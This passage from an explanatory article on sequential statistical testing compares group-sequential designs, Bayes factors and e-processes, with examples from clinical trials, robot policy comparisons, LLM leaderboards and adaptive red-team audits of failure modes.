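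Sequential testing saves the most pairs when the difference is large. With a 90% share, the calibrated rule needs about half as many pairs as the single test and loses 2 points of power. With a 75% share, it saves 3.5 pairs on average and loses 13 points. The sequential test is useful because evaluators rarely know the share in advance. If they knew it was 90%, they could plan a McNemar test with 12 pairs and get 89% power, almost the same as the sequential test with a cut-off of 20, which also uses 12 pairs on average.

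Early stopping also exaggerates the difference, since the test is most likely to stop when luck has added to a real effect. After a stop at 8–0, the observed share is 100% even if the true share is 75%. Sokolova and Sokolov recommend reporting a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with at least 95% probability, all contain the true value.

### Planned looks with a t-test

Group-sequential tests, used in clinical trials since the 1970s, allow early stopping without a Bayes factor. The researcher plans a few looks at the data and raises the cut-offs so that the overall Type I error rate is 5%. Stuart Pocock's version uses the same cut-off at every look. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's version starts with a very high cut-off and lowers it at each look, ending close to that of the ordinary test.

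For continuous scores, a Bayes factor with a symmetric prior rises with $|t|$ at every look, so a Bayes factor stopping rule is equivalent to a t-test with particular cut-offs. Pawel and Held (2026) use this correspondence in *Bayes Factor Group Sequential Designs* to calculate error rates without simulation. The table below gives the cut-offs for five looks at paired tasks. The classical cut-offs are large-sample values for a two-sided 5% test.

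| Tasks so far | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocock | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.41 |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 4.56 | 3.23 | 2.63 | 2.28 | 2.04 |
| Bayes factor of 20, σ = 1 | 3.42 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 3.33 | 3.35 |

If the evaluator looks only at these five points, Pocock's test detects every difference that the Bayes factor detects, as well as some that it misses. The large-sample values are somewhat too low when there are few tasks, but the evaluator can correct them by simulation, as for a single look.

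Sokolova and Sokolov simulated two groups of up to 200 patients each, with true success rates of 30% and 45%. A group-sequential test similar to O'Brien and Fleming's had 86.1% power, the betting e-process had 72.3%, and a Bayesian rule had 68.8% after they raised its posterior threshold from 0.975 to about 0.998 to control false alarms. On average, the group-sequential test and the e-process stopped after about 140 patients per group, and the Bayesian rule stopped after 134. Under continuous monitoring, however, the e-process had more power than the group-sequential test.

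An evaluator who can plan when to check the results should prefer a group-sequential test. An e-process is easier to justify when the team doesn't know in advance how often it will check the results or whether it will extend the evaluation. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that the two approaches are formally equivalent but have different aims. Adaptive trial designs are meant to use exactly all of α, while e-values leave some of it unused in exchange for flexibility. *Anytime Valid Tests of Conditional Independence Under Model-X* (2022) notes that tests with a maximum sample size tend to have more power than open-ended ones.

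*Balancing Evidentiary Value and Sample Size of Adaptive Designs* (2025) compares group-sequential designs with four analyses to a fixed sample of 50. To keep the same power and error rate, Pocock's and O'Brien and Fleming's designs need a maximum sample size above 50, although studies that find a significant result use fewer on average. If the budget is an absolute limit, planning to stop early slightly reduces the power available at that limit.

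Sequential testing can reduce the number of observations enough to allow a much stricter error rate. Pramanik, Johnson and Bhattacharya (2018), in *A Modified Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, found that a sequential test at the 0.5% level needs about as many observations on average as a fixed-sample test at 5%.

An evaluator can also stop when the Bayes factor indicates that there is probably no difference. Pawel and Held recalculated a psychology design with up to 100 people per group and 61 looks, which stopped when the Bayes factor reached 30 to 1 for a difference or 6 to 1 for no difference. With no true difference, it stopped for the null 71.3% of the time and used an average of 65.9 people per group. Stopping for the null cannot add false alarms, but it reduces power. Classical designs have equivalent "futility" rules, so this saving is not unique to Bayes factors either.

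### Comparing robots from few trials

Robotics researchers face the same shortage of trials as safety evaluators, because a person must reset the scene after each attempt. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of robot control policies by their success rates. Their method, STEP, fixes a maximum number of trials and divides α evenly among the steps. At each step, it uses an optimisation program to find the largest set of results that can count as a difference while keeping the Type I error rate within the limit, whatever success rate the two policies share.

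They compared STEP with a betting test that allows unlimited trials and with a method by Tze Leung Lai that relies on a large-sample approximation. In simulations, all three kept the error rate below 5%, but Barnard's test did not when it was repeated after every trial. The table shows when each sequential method would have stopped on data the researchers had already collected. The error limit was 5% for the first three tasks, which used real robots, and 1% for the others, which were simulated.

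| Task | Success rates | Trials collected per policy | Betting test | Lai | STEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel | 56% and 92% | 50 | 20 | 17 | 19 |
| Cleaning up a spill | 28% and 80% | 50 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Carrot on a plate | 68% and 76% | 100 | no decision | no decision | no decision |
| Spoon on a towel | 8% and 39% | 500 | 33 | 36 | 36 |
| Aubergine in a basket | 40% and 56% | 500 | 192 | 125 | 131 |
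| Stacking cubes | 0% and 3% | 500 | 329 | 417 | 225 |

Across the three simulated tasks, STEP needed a total of 392 trials per policy, compared with 554 for the betting test and 578 for Lai's method. Each figure comes from a single sequence of results, so differences of a few trials mean little. The large differences are consistent with the simulations, in which the betting test lost power when the two rates were close and Lai's method performed poorly when both were near 0 or 1. Safety evaluators often compare failure rates near zero, where STEP had its clearest advantage.

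The number of trials saved relative to the full 50 or 500 depends on how large the original budget was. If the researchers had known the success rates, they could have used the large-sample formula to plan a fixed test with 80% power, which would have needed about 15 trials per policy for the towel and about 180 for the aubergine. STEP stopped at 19 and 131. Its main benefit was that they didn't have to guess the difference beforehand. It could not settle the carrot comparison, which Snyder and colleagues estimate would need a budget of 500 trials.

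### Comparing language models

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, applied e-processes to ten language models on four benchmarks. They ran each full benchmark repeatedly and compared all 45 pairs of models after every run, while keeping the probability of ever reporting any false difference at or below α. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, their method separated 41 of the 45 pairs after two runs, using 67% fewer runs than the strongest competing method.

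Two runs of a full benchmark involve many more answers than a small evaluation set, so this result is weak evidence about sets of ten or twenty tasks. The claim also covers only these exact questions, not new ones from the same source.

In their simulations, methods that treat questions as a stream of independent, interchangeable items produced too many false differences when the turns of a conversation depended on each other, or when each model was better on some items and the averages were nearly equal. To avoid this, Gao and colleagues combine dependent items into blocks and bet on each block in proportion to its share of the benchmark. An evaluator with a small set can get similar protection by presenting the tasks in random order and treating each conversation as one result.

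### Choosing the next trial from earlier results

Red-teamers look for a weakness and then exploit it, so their prompts are not a random sample. Ville's inequality can still hold, because it requires only that each bet be fair given everything that has happened so far. But the null hypothesis must then be true for every prompt the red-teamer might choose.

Zhou and colleagues built a test for such audits. Their null hypothesis is that a system has no failure mode, meaning it meets a target success rate on every group that makes up at least 5% of all cases. Suppose the target is 83% and the auditor suspects a group with a success rate of 63%. Each failure multiplies the evidence by 0.37/0.17 = 2.18, and each success multiplies it by 0.63/0.83 = 0.76. If the true rate is 83%, the average multiplier is 1, and if the true rate is higher, the average is below 1. The auditor can therefore switch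 between groups at will without raising the false-alarm rate above 5%. Four failures in a row bring the evidence to 22, enough to reject the null.

The tests used science questions with artificially added failures and a system that extracts social information from clinical notes. The baselines were sampling evenly across known groups and sampling from a model trained in advance. With the same 5% limit, adaptive auditors found failure modes more often than the baselines did, and with fewer cases. An auditor given the locations of the failures in advance needed only 15–25 cases.

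These numbers are small partly because the test can show that a system fails on some group of cases but does not estimate average safety or compare two versions. Passing the audit is informative only if the auditor is good at finding failures. In the experiments, the weaker auditors often passed systems that had a failure mode.

The same caution applies to discordant pairs. If on every prompt the two versions are equally likely to fail, each discordant pair is equally likely to favour either version, however the red-teamer chose the prompt, and the cut-off of 20 remains valid. If the versions have different weaknesses but the same average failure rate, a red-teamer who concentrates on the new version's weaknesses will soon push the Bayes factor past 20. The evaluator can then report that the versions differ on the prompts tried, but not that the new one is less safe overall. That claim requires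 a random sample of prompts from the tasks that matter.

Random sampling may not reduce efficiency much. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured one model's average accuracy on simulated sets of questions, using records of earlier models to choose the most informative next question. No selection rule was best on every set, and uniform random sampling often matched or beat the adaptive rules.
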